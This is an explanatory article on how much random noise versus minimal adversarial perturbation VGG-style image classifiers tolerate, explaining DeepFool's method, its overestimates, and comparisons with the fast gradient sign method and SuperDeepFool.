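# Random noise versus minimal adversarial perturbations: how much change VGG-style image classifiers tolerate, and how DeepFool measures it

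## The two kinds of perturbation and the VGG networks

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or the thousand kinds of objects and animals in ImageNet, the photograph collection that most of this research uses. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Two kinds of small change, or perturbation, can make such a network misclassify a picture. Random noise adds an independent random amount to every pixel, regardless of the network. An adversarial perturbation is a pattern computed from the network itself to change its answer while altering the picture as little as possible. Many networks give the same answer under heavy random noise but a different one under an adversarial perturbation too faint for a person to notice.

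### Images as points, classes as regions

A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, the intensities of red, green and blue. A 224 by 224 image is therefore a vector $x$ of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. We call this number the input dimension, $d$. MNIST, an older and much easier test collection, contains grey 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits, so its input dimension is $d = 784$.

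A classifier with $L$ classes computes $L$ class scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_L(x)$ from $x$. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, $\hat{k}(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$. Most networks end in a softmax layer, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the predicted class.

Every point in the space therefore gets a class, including the vast majority of points, which look like television static. The space is divided into regions, one or more per class. The decision boundary, where regions meet, is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal. Papers often treat one pair of classes at a time. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) define the boundary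 between classes $i$ and $j$ as the set where $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$. That set is slightly too large for the present purpose, because it includes points where $i$ and $j$ tie but a third class beats both, so crossing it there doesn't change the predicted class.

### Three measures of tolerance

The length of a perturbation $r$ is its l2 norm, which is Pythagoras's theorem with $d$ terms: $\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{r_1^2 + \dots + r_d^2}$. The adversarial distance of an image is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class:

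$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) \neq \hat{k}(x).$$

This is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. (By convention, landing exactly on the boundary counts as a change of class.) Nobody has a practical way to compute it exactly for a large network. DeepFool, the algorithm behind many of the VGG figures, estimates it by treating the network as locally linear. Search algorithms of this kind return an upper bound on the distance, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*, because any perturbation that changes the class is at least as long as the shortest one.

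For the random-direction distance, one draws a direction $v$ of length 1, with all directions equally likely, and walks along it both ways until the class changes:

$$\min |t| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+tv) \neq \hat{k}(x).$$

The result depends on the draw, so experimenters average over many.

The noise error rate is the probability that $\hat{k}(x+n) \neq y$, where $y$ is the true class and $n$ is noise of a fixed strength. One estimates it from repeated draws. The noise is usually Gaussian, with each entry drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. In high dimensions, the length of this noise vector stays close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so adding it is nearly the same as taking a step of fixed length in a random direction. The noise error rate and the random-direction distance therefore give related information, but they aren't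 interchangeable. Each noise draw moves the image only one way along a line, and an error rate against the true class includes images that the network already misclassified without noise.

### Pixel scales and divisors

Perturbation lengths reported in this literature often seem inconsistent, mostly because experiments use different pixel scales. Image files usually store intensities from 0 to 255, but many experiments rescale them to between 0 and 1, which makes the length of the same perturbation 255 times smaller. For example, changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by one grey level, which no viewer would notice, gives a perturbation of length 388 on the 0 to 255 scale and 1.5 on the 0 to 1 scale.

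*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) allowed perturbations an l2 norm of up to 2000, which is 4% of the norm of an average ImageNet validation image (about 50,000). *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) adopted the same limit and gives the pixel range as 0 to 255. On the 0 to 1 scale, now the common convention, the limit would be 7.8.

Preprocessing can also distort the measured distance. The larger VGG networks subtract the average training colour from every pixel, which shifts the original and perturbed images equally and leaves the distance between them unchanged. Many later networks also divide each colour channel by its standard deviation, roughly 0.22 on the 0 to 1 scale. Distances measured after this division are more than four times too large.

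Some authors divide the norm of the perturbation by the norm of the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, reported the average of $\Delta(x)/\|x\|_2$ as 0.0027 for CaffeNet and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, two ImageNet networks. This ratio has the advantage of being the same on either pixel scale, but it depends on whether $\|x\|_2$ is measured before or after subtracting the average colour, since subtraction reduces the norm and so raises the ratio. Assuming a typical image norm of 50,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, the two averages correspond to perturbation norms of about 135 and 95, or 0.5 and 0.4 on the 0 to 1 scale. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in the review *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, described these perturbations as 100 times smaller than a typical image. This understates their 2015 result, in which the perturbations were about 370 times smaller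 for CaffeNet and 530 times smaller for GoogLeNet.

Scionis and colleagues, like Paiton and colleagues, require the perturbed image to remain a legal image, with every value between 0 and 1. The definition in *DeepFool* does not. This restriction can make the shortest perturbation longer but not shorter.

### VGG-16, VGG-19 and VGG-F

VGG stands for the Visual Geometry Group at the University of Oxford. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) wanted to test how depth alone affects accuracy, so they kept the rest of the design simple. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and records a weighted sum at each position. In VGG-16 and VGG-19, every filter covers 3 by 3 positions and moves one position at a time. After each convolutional layer, the network sets negative values to zero. Max-pooling layers keep only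 the largest value in each 2 by 2 square, which halves the width and height.

VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, with a pooling layer after each block. VGG-19 has sixteen, in blocks of 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4. In both networks, the number of filters per layer rises from 64 in the first block through 128 and 256 to 512 in the last two, while pooling shrinks the image from 224 by 224 to 7 by 7. Three fully connected layers follow, with 4096, 4096 and 1000 outputs. Each output in these layers depends on every input to its layer, and the final 1000 outputs are the class scores. VGG-16 has 138 million adjustable weights and VGG-19 has 144 million. In each network, about 103 million of them are in the first fully connected layer.

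Three layers of 3 by 3 filters in a row cover the same 7 by 7 patch as a single layer of 7 by 7 filters, but they use 27 weights for every 49 in the single layer and apply three non-linear steps instead of one. Adding layers improved accuracy up to a point. In Simonyan and Zisserman's tests at a single image size, an 11-layer version misclassified 29.6% of validation images, while the best 16-layer and 19-layer versions misclassified 25.6% and 25.5%. Part of that gain came from a better training procedure. The networks took second place in classification and first in localisation at the 2014 ImageNet competition.

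Despite its name, VGG-F is a different sort of network. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014), a comparison the same Oxford group published a few months earlier, introduced it as CNN-F, with F for "fast". It has five convolutional and three fully connected layers. Its speed comes from the first layer, where large 11 by 11 filters move four pixels at a time. The design closely follows AlexNet, the 2012 network that made convolutional networks the standard method for ImageNet. AlexNet's five convolutional layers have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, and VGG-F's have 64, 256, 256, 256 and 256. A finding that holds for both VGG-F and VGG-19 therefore holds across networks that differ in depth and design, though both take images of the same size and so share the same $d$.

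These networks were practical for robustness research. The Oxford group released the trained weights for free, so researchers could avoid training the deep ones, which took two to three weeks each on four graphics processors. The networks were also accurate, and their plain layout made it simple to compute gradients, which adversarial methods need. Fawzi and colleagues used VGG-F and VGG-19 as their ImageNet networks in 2016. The study of universal perturbations that year tested VGG-F, VGG-16 and VGG-19 alongside CaffeNet (a close copy of AlexNet), GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

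ResNet-152 belongs to the family that displaced VGG. Residual networks, or ResNets, add the input of each block to its output, which makes much deeper networks trainable. Vision transformers, which came later, cut the image into patches and learn how relevant the patches are to one another. Robustness studies now mostly use these two families and their descendants. For example, *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) evaluates a ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses two convolutional networks and two transformers, all four hardened by training on adversarial images. Architecture matters for noise as well, since *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) finds that transformers generally tolerate everyday distortions better than ResNets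 do. VGG-16 is still used as a baseline. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) runs DeepFool against it, and *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) includes a version of it among seven hardened networks.

### The first comparison with noise

The contrast between chosen and random perturbations is older than the VGG networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the shortest perturbation that would move an image into a class of their choosing. They fed the problem to a standard optimiser as a trade-off: minimise $c\|r\|$ plus the network's loss for the target class, with every pixel held between 0 and 1. A larger $c$ puts a higher price on length, so the best answer comes from the largest $c$ at which the image still changes class. (The 2013 text has "minimum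 c", apparently a slip; the 2017 review by Fawzi and colleagues has the maximum.)

They measured size as the root-mean-square change per pixel, $\|r\|_2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixels. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 has a size of about 0.1 on this measure, which makes it easy to compare with adversarial perturbations. For MNIST, multiplying by $\sqrt{784} = 28$ gives the l2 norm. The table gives their results for six small networks. The adversarial column shows the average size at which every training image was misclassified.

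| Network | Error on clean training images | Adversarial size for 100% error | Error under noise of 0.1 | Error under noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight penalty | 6.7% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, medium penalty | 10% | 0.10 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, very strong penalty | 21.2% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0.058 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
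| Autoencoder with 400 units | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

For the network with two layers of 100 units, adversarial perturbations of average size 0.058 caused errors on every image. Noise nearly twice as large caused no errors, and noise five times as large caused errors on 5% of them. The noise figures are rough. Two of the linear networks seem to do better with noise than without it, most likely because Szegedy and colleagues tested noise on a smaller sample of images.

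A second experiment used test images and properly matched the size of the noise to that of the adversarial perturbations. Three networks had error rates of 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.1% on the clean images. Gaussian noise of size 0.06 raised these by at most half a percentage point, to 2.2%, 2.6% and 2.4%. Adversarial perturbations with average sizes between 0.058 and 0.062 raised them to 100%.

Perturbations computed for one network also caused more errors in other networks than random noise did, so whatever makes these directions harmful is partly common to different networks. At their original size, perturbations made for the first network produced 26.2% errors in a network of a different shape trained on the same images, and 5.9% in one trained on entirely separate images. Scaled up to a size of 0.1, they produced 98% and 43% errors, while noise of that size produced 2.8% and 2.7%.

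The noise comparison covered only these small MNIST networks, none of them convolutional. For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues reported an average adversarial perturbation size of 0.0065 over 64 randomly chosen images, but gave no noise figure. If $n$ counts all three colour values of each pixel, that is an l2 norm of about 2.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, roughly five times what *DeepFool* later implied for the very similar CaffeNet. Part of the difference surely arises because the AlexNet examples all had to be classified as "ostrich", which is seldom the nearest class.

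Szegedy and colleagues guessed that random noise rarely produces the adversarial images an optimiser finds every time because these images might form a set that has extremely low probability but lies close to almost every real image, much as there are rational numbers close to every real number. The geometric explanation that Fawzi and colleagues gave in 2016 needs only a fairly flat decision boundary and a large input dimension $d$. Under these conditions, a classifier can tolerate random noise up to about $\sqrt{d}$ times the adversarial distance.

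## How DeepFool estimates the distance to the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented DeepFool at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2016. The algorithm builds on a short formula that gives the exact adversarial distance for a linear classifier. A neural network isn't linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates each class score fairly well. DeepFool applies the formula to this approximation, moves the image accordingly, and repeats with a new approximation at the new point until the predicted class changes.

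### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Suppose there are only two classes and a single score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, where $w$ is a vector of weights and $b$ is a constant. The classifier picks one class when $f(x)$ is positive and the other when it is negative. The decision boundary, where $f(x) = 0$, is flat and perpendicular to $w$.

A perturbation $r$ changes the score by $w^\top r$, so it reaches the boundary when $w^\top r = -f(x)$. Many perturbations do this. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w^\top r| \le \|w\|_2 \|r\|_2$, so each of them has a length of at least $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$. Only a perturbation parallel to $w$ is that short, which leaves one candidate:

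$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The distance to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the fastest rate at which the score can change as the image changes. A large score therefore doesn't imply a distant boundary. For example, multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten makes every score ten times larger but doesn't move the boundary.

### Following a curved boundary

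When $f$ is not linear, its gradient $\nabla f(x)$ takes the place of $w$. The gradient lists how fast the score changes with each input value, and it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. At the current point $x_i$, DeepFool treats the score after a further perturbation $r$ as $f(x_i) + \nabla f(x_i)^\top r$. With $g_i$ as shorthand for the gradient at $x_i$, the linear formula gives the step

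$$x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i, \qquad r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|g_i\|_2^2}\, g_i.$$

The loop ends as soon as $f(x_{i+1})$ has the opposite sign to $f(x_0)$, the score of the original image. The perturbation is the sum of all the steps, and its length is the estimate of the adversarial distance.

As an example with two input values, suppose the score is $f(x, y) = 1 - x - y^2$ and DeepFool starts at $(0, 0.5)$, where the score is 0.75. The gradient is $(-1, -2y)$, which is $(-1, -1)$ here, with a squared length of 2. The step is therefore $-\frac{0.75}{2}(-1, -1) = (0.375, 0.375)$, which leads to $(0.375, 0.875)$, where the score is $-0.141$. The sign has changed, so DeepFool stops after one step with an estimated distance of $0.375\sqrt{2} = 0.530$.

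Calculus gives the true distance. Points on the boundary satisfy $x = 1 - y^2$, so their squared distance from the start is $(1 - y^2)^2 + (y - 0.5)^2$. This is smallest when $4y^3 - 2y - 1 = 0$, or $y \approx 0.885$. The nearest boundary point is $(0.217, 0.885)$, at a distance of 0.442, so DeepFool's estimate is 20% too long. The estimate is too long because the linear approximation replaces the curved boundary with the straight line $x + y = 1.25$. That line touches the curve at $(0.75, 0.5)$ and lies beyond it everywhere else, so the shortest path to the line crosses the real boundary before reaching the line.

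Starting on the other side of the same boundary causes the opposite problem. At $(1, 1)$ the score is $-1$. Three steps lead to $(0.8, 0.6)$, $(0.734, 0.521)$ and $(0.731, 0.518)$, with scores of $-0.16$, $-0.006$ and $-0.00001$. Each step falls slightly short, so in exact arithmetic the sign would never change and the loop would never end. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool often converges onto the boundary like this, so they multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. Here, the extra 2% moves the point to $(0.726, 0.509)$, where the score is $+0.015$. This overshoot makes the reported distances up to 2% longer. (The 0.530 above leaves it out.)

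### Newton's method and the missing guarantee

The rapid fall of those scores towards zero is typical of Newton's method, the standard technique for solving $f(x) = 0$. With one unknown, Newton's method subtracts $f(x)/f'(x)$ at each step. An image gives one equation with $d$ unknowns, so the solutions form a surface, and the linearised equation also has infinitely many solutions. Walker and Watson (1990), in *Least-Change Secant Update Methods for Underdetermined Systems*, analysed the version that always takes the shortest step that solves the linearised equation. Numerical analysts call it the normal flow algorithm because each step is perpendicular (normal) to the surface of constant score through the current point. For a single score, it is identical to two-class DeepFool.

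Walker and Watson proved that the algorithm converges to a solution if the starting score is close enough to zero, the derivatives vary smoothly and the gradient doesn't become too small. They also pointed out that you can't tell in advance which solution it will reach, since the solutions aren't isolated points. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, proved a similar result for two-class DeepFool. Their theorem also guarantees only a point on the boundary, not that the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary there, as the shortest one must be.

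Each DeepFool step takes the shortest route from the current point to the current approximate boundary. After the first step, the original image no longer influences the direction, so a series of short steps in changing directions can add up to a larger perturbation than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described the algorithm as greedy and stated that it isn't guaranteed to find the minimum. They based their confidence in it on how small its perturbations were in practice.

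The convergence proofs don't cover VGG networks. These networks are built from convolutions, max-pooling and layers that set negative values to zero, so their class scores are piecewise linear, with a gradient that is constant within each piece and jumps between pieces. If the nearest boundary were in the same piece as the image, the linear approximation would be exact and one step would be enough. But VGG-16 sets negative values to zero at millions of positions, so a perturbation large enough to change the class will almost certainly cross many pieces. DeepFool works well when the gradient changes little overall between the image and the boundary, even if it jumps often.

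### Choosing among many classes

With more than two classes, DeepFool compares the original class $k_0 = \hat{k}(x_0)$ with every rival $k$. At the current point it computes the score difference and the gradient difference,

$$f'_k = f_k(x_i) - f_{k_0}(x_i), \qquad w'_k = \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_{k_0}(x_i).$$

The linear formula puts the boundary with class $k$ at a distance of $|f'_k|/\|w'_k\|_2$. DeepFool selects the class $l$ for which this distance is smallest, and steps to that boundary:

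$$r_i = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_2^2}\, w'_l.$$

The minus sign is gone because the step now raises the rival class's score relative to the original class's score. The loop ends when the predicted class is no longer $k_0$.

The class with the nearest boundary is often not the one with the second-highest score. Suppose the second-highest class trails by 2 points and its gradient difference has length 4, while another class trails by 3 points and its gradient difference has length 10. The estimated distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so DeepFool moves the image toward the lower-scoring class. It chooses again at every step, and the image can end up in a different class from the one it first moved toward.

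If all the class scores are linear, the region belonging to $k_0$ is a convex polyhedron, a many-sided solid with flat faces. DeepFool's first step then goes exactly to the nearest face. For a real network, DeepFool in effect builds a new polyhedron around the current point at each step.

The calculation should use the raw class scores from before the softmax layer. Softmax leaves the boundary in the same place but makes the linear approximation much worse, because it flattens the scores of confidently classified images. In a two-class network whose raw scores are linear, with one class leading by 10 points, a step computed from the softmax outputs would be about 1,100 times the correct length. The gradients would also be close to zero, so rounding would add to the error. The original DeepFool code comes with instructions to remove the softmax layer.

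### What a search costs

Computing gradients takes nearly all of DeepFool's running time. Backpropagation, the standard method, needs a separate backward pass through the network for each class score, so one step of the full algorithm on a thousand-class ImageNet network takes a thousand passes.

The code that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues released avoids most of this computation. By default, it uses only the ten classes that score highest on the original image (the predicted class and nine others), so each step needs ten gradients. The search still ends when the prediction changes to any other class, so the result remains an upper bound on the adversarial distance, but the algorithm can miss a nearer boundary with a class outside the ten. CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, has the same default. In a similar library, thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.deepfool* computes the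 gradients of all the class scores, and its documentation recommends the attack only for tasks with few classes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that DeepFool typically needed fewer than three steps. In tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, it averaged 14 gradient computations per image on a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 23 on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

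The released Python code differs from the published algorithm in ways that slightly affect the results. It adds the 2% overshoot inside the loop, before checking the class, so that steps no longer always fall short of the boundary. It also lengthens every step by 0.0001 and stops after 50 steps. The demonstration script divides each colour channel by its standard deviation before running the attack, which inflates the perturbation lengths the attack returns.

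When DeepFool fails to change an image's class, it gives no valid distance for that image. This happened for 0.9% of images in the ResNet-50 test by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues. Dropping such images could bias an average, particularly if they tend to lie far from the boundary. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to track how the distance changes while a network trains. When the attack failed, they added Gaussian noise to the image and tried again until it succeeded. They also describe a variant from earlier work that needs less computation. It takes a single step towards a chosen class and uses the distance from the linear formula. Without a check that the class has changed, that distance can be too short as well as too long.

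DeepFool is still in use. A February 2025 release of *Adversarial Library* (2025), another open-source collection, added a version that attacks many images in parallel and stops on each image separately.

### Other ways to measure length

The $\ell_2$ norm is the $p = 2$ case of the $\ell_p$ norm, which is defined for any number $p \ge 1$ as $(\sum_j |r_j|^p)^{1/p}$ for a vector $r$. As $p$ grows, the largest entry counts for more. In the limit, this gives the $\ell_\infty$ norm, or maximum norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry.

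DeepFool needs only two changes to minimise another of these norms. With $q = p/(p-1)$, the distance to the approximate boundary of class $k$ becomes $|f'_k|/\|w'_k\|_q$, and the step becomes

$$r_i = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_q^q}\, |w'_l|^{q-1} \odot \text{sign}(w'_l),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Setting $p = 2$ gives $q = 2$ and recovers the original step. For the maximum norm, $q = 1$ and the step is $\frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_1}\text{sign}(w'_l)$, which changes every input value by the same amount. At the other extreme, $p = 1$, the formula breaks down because $q$ is infinite, but its limit is simple: the whole step goes into the input value with the largest gradient difference.

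### The fast gradient sign method

Changing every value by the same amount was already the basis of a popular attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, which uses a single gradient:

$$r = \epsilon\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here $J$ is the loss that training minimises, $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ is the true class, and $\epsilon$ is a preset limit on the change to any one value. The formula comes from considering how much a perturbation within that limit can change a linear score. The score changes by $w^\top r$, which is largest when each entry of $r$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as the matching weight. If the weights have an average size of $m$, this largest change is $\epsilon m d$, which grows in proportion to the input dimension $d$ while the change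 to each pixel stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to explain adversarial perturbations, without assuming anything unusual about deep networks.

For logistic regression, a linear two-class model, the method finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, it raised such a model's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten MNIST digits, the same $\epsilon$ produced error rates of 99.9% in a linear classifier and 89.4% in a neural network. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 0.1$ produced an error rate of 87%.

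The fast gradient sign method has a weakness as a measure of distance because it changes every input value by the full $\epsilon$, however close the boundary is. The l2 norm of the perturbation is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST gives a length of 7, while a typical digit has a norm of about 9. Goodfellow and colleagues made GoogLeNet misclassify a photograph, in their best-known example, by changing each value by about one grey level. Even that perturbation was almost four times as long as the average distance DeepFool later estimated for GoogLeNet.

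### The original tests

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and with L-BFGS, the general-purpose optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. The L-BFGS method penalises the length of the perturbation and has to repeat the whole minimisation for each penalty weight it tries. It would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss isn't.

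The tests covered six networks: two for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet networks CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. None was a VGG network. The paper's conclusion mentions eight classifiers, but the results cover only six. The table shows the average length of the perturbation divided by the norm of the image, followed by the time per image.

| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
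|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.20; 110 ms | 1.0; 20 ms | 0.25; over 4 s |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.11; 50 ms | 0.39; 10 ms | 0.12; over 2 s |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 0.023; 1,100 ms | 0.12; 180 ms | 0.024; over 50 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 0.030; 220 ms | 0.13; 50 ms | 0.039; over 7 s |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 42.6% | 0.0027; 510 ms | 0.035; 50 ms | not reported |
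| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 31.3% | 0.0019; 800 ms | 0.047; 80 ms | not reported |

The ImageNet times come from a graphics card and the others from a 2015 laptop, so the two sets aren't comparable. Within each row, DeepFool was more than 30 times faster than L-BFGS and found perturbations that were 4% to 23% shorter. Its advantage in speed was more impressive than its advantage in length, which was within about 10% on two of the four networks.

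The gap with the fast gradient sign method was much larger. Its perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times as long as DeepFool's on the small networks, 13 times as long on CaffeNet and 25 times as long on GoogLeNet. Some of this gap comes from the set-up. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single $\epsilon$ for each network, the smallest that made it misclassify 90% of the images, so most images received a larger perturbation than they needed. They also measured l2 length, which the fast gradient sign method isn't designed to minimise. When they repeated the comparison on the four small networks with the maximum norm, using the matching version of DeepFool, the fast gradient sign perturbations were 1.9 to 3 times as large, so DeepFool was still clearly the better measuring tool, though by a smaller margin.

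These tests could rank the methods but couldn't show how close any of them came to the true adversarial distance. The shortest successful perturbation found for an image is the best estimate so far, and a better algorithm may find a shorter one. L-BFGS, the only other method that searched carefully for a small perturbation, had no ImageNet results, so DeepFool's two ImageNet averages could be compared only with those of the fast gradient sign method.

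### How a coarse estimate misjudged robustness

The factor by which an estimate exceeds the true distance varies, so overestimates can distort comparisons between networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed this variation using fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained network.

They first trained the four small networks for five more epochs (passes through the training data) on nothing but perturbed images. One copy of each network saw images perturbed by DeepFool, and another saw images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. A third copy continued on clean images. By DeepFool's measure, fine-tuning on DeepFool images increased the average distance to the boundary by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for Network in Network. Fine-tuning on fast gradient sign images could reduce it. The errors on clean test images also moved in opposite directions:

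| Network | Clean images | DeepFool images | Fast gradient sign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the fast gradient sign perturbations were too large. To check, they doubled and tripled the DeepFool perturbations before fine-tuning, and the resulting networks were less robust than those fine-tuned with the original perturbations. On MNIST, perturbations that large can change which digit an image shows. One made a 1 look like a 7, so training a network to keep calling it a 1 taught it the wrong label.

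Training on fast gradient sign images can also help. Goodfellow and colleagues had done this on MNIST, giving clean and perturbed images equal weight in the loss and recomputing the perturbations as the network changed. This lowered one network's clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. In a larger version of the network, it cut the error on fast gradient sign images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead changed this error little. It was 86.2% when the noise added or subtracted $\epsilon$ at random for each pixel, and 90.4% when the noise was drawn uniformly from between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

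The clearest evidence about measurement came from another run with Network in Network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues again fine-tuned it on fast gradient sign images, but cut the learning rate by 90% and estimated robustness after each epoch with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. According to DeepFool, the network became less robust after the first epoch. The fast gradient sign estimate did not show this drop, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the training helped from the start. It also overstated the later improvement.

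When a network fine-tuned on DeepFool images gets a higher DeepFool estimate, its boundary may have moved farther away or changed shape so that DeepFool takes a less direct path to it. Determining which happened requires a more accurate attack. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later showed that DeepFool's estimates can be several times too large.

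## How far DeepFool's estimate lies above the true minimum

DeepFool, like any attack, gives only an upper bound on the adversarial distance, because the decision boundary could be much nearer in a direction the attack did not search.

The resulting errors can distort comparisons between groups of images as well as between networks. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) examines whether some groups of inputs lie closer to the boundary than others. It uses DeepFool and a slower attack to find the share of each group whose distance exceeds a threshold, and acknowledges that both attacks give upper bounds. Overestimates can only raise these shares. If an attack works less well on one group, that group will look more robust than it is.

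Researchers can judge DeepFool's error without knowing the true minimum distance by checking whether its perturbations have properties the shortest one must have, or by searching for shorter adversarial perturbations.

### Two properties of the shortest perturbation

The shortest perturbation ends on the decision boundary, because if it ended beyond the boundary, you could shorten it and still change the class. It is also perpendicular to the boundary, at least where the boundary is smooth, because otherwise you could shorten it by moving its end point slightly along the boundary. The gradient of the score difference between the two classes is perpendicular to their boundary, so the shortest perturbation is parallel to this gradient at its end point.

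Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested whether DeepFool's perturbations end on the decision boundary. They multiplied the perturbations by factors between 0 and 1 and recorded the fooling rate, which is the share of images that the shortened perturbations still push into another class. If the perturbations were as short as possible, this rate would drop sharply as soon as the factor fell below 1. For DeepFool on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only near 0.9, so a typical perturbation went about 10% too far in its own direction. DeepFool's deliberate 2% overshoot explains little of this excess. The rest probably comes from the last step, which can carry the image well past a curved boundary.

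A line search easily fixes this fault. It looks for the point between $x$ and $x + r$ where the class changes, and it needs only predictions, not gradients. On four CIFAR-10 networks, it shortened DeepFool's median perturbation by 15% to 19%.

The direction of the perturbation is a bigger problem. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point, which would be 1 for a perturbation perpendicular to the decision boundary. DeepFool's cosine was 0.89 (27° from perpendicular) on LeNet, a small early convolutional network, but 0.21 (78°) on WRN-28-10, a wide 28-layer residual network, and 0.14 (82°) on ResNet-18. On the two residual networks, the perturbations ran almost along the boundary, but they were still far from random. A random direction in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02.

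If the boundary were flat, a perturbation with a cosine of 0.21 would be 4.8 times as long as the shortest one, but the shorter perturbations that other attacks found on WRN-28-10 suggest a factor of two to three. The gradient of these networks varies a lot from point to point, so its direction at a single point can differ from the general slope of the boundary nearby. A low cosine is therefore good evidence that DeepFool has missed the shortest perturbation, but it doesn't show how large the error is.

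A perturbation can end on the boundary and be perpendicular to it without being the shortest. For the score from the previous section, $f(x, y) = 1 - x - y^2$, DeepFool's first step from $(0, 0)$ leads to $(1, 0)$, which is exactly on the boundary, and the step is perpendicular to the boundary there. The step has length 1, but the point $(0.5, 0.707)$ is also on the boundary and is only 0.866 from $(0, 0)$.

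### SuperDeepFool

From the other starting point in that example, $(0, 0.5)$, DeepFool's perturbation has both faults. It ends at $(0.375, 0.875)$ and has length 0.530, 20% more than the true distance of 0.442. A line search locates the point where the path crosses the boundary, $(0.323, 0.823)$. Stopping there shortens the perturbation to 0.457, which is still 3% too long.

The remaining error comes from the direction. The gradient at the crossing point is $g = (-1, -1.646)$, while the perturbation $r = (0.323, 0.323)$ points along a diagonal, about 14° off the perpendicular. Projecting $r$ onto the line of the gradient removes the part that runs along the boundary:

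$$r' = \frac{r^\top g}{\|g\|_2^2}\, g = (0.230, 0.379).$$

The new perturbation has length 0.444. It leads to a point with a score of $-0.003$, so it still changes the class. Its length is within half a percent of the true distance.

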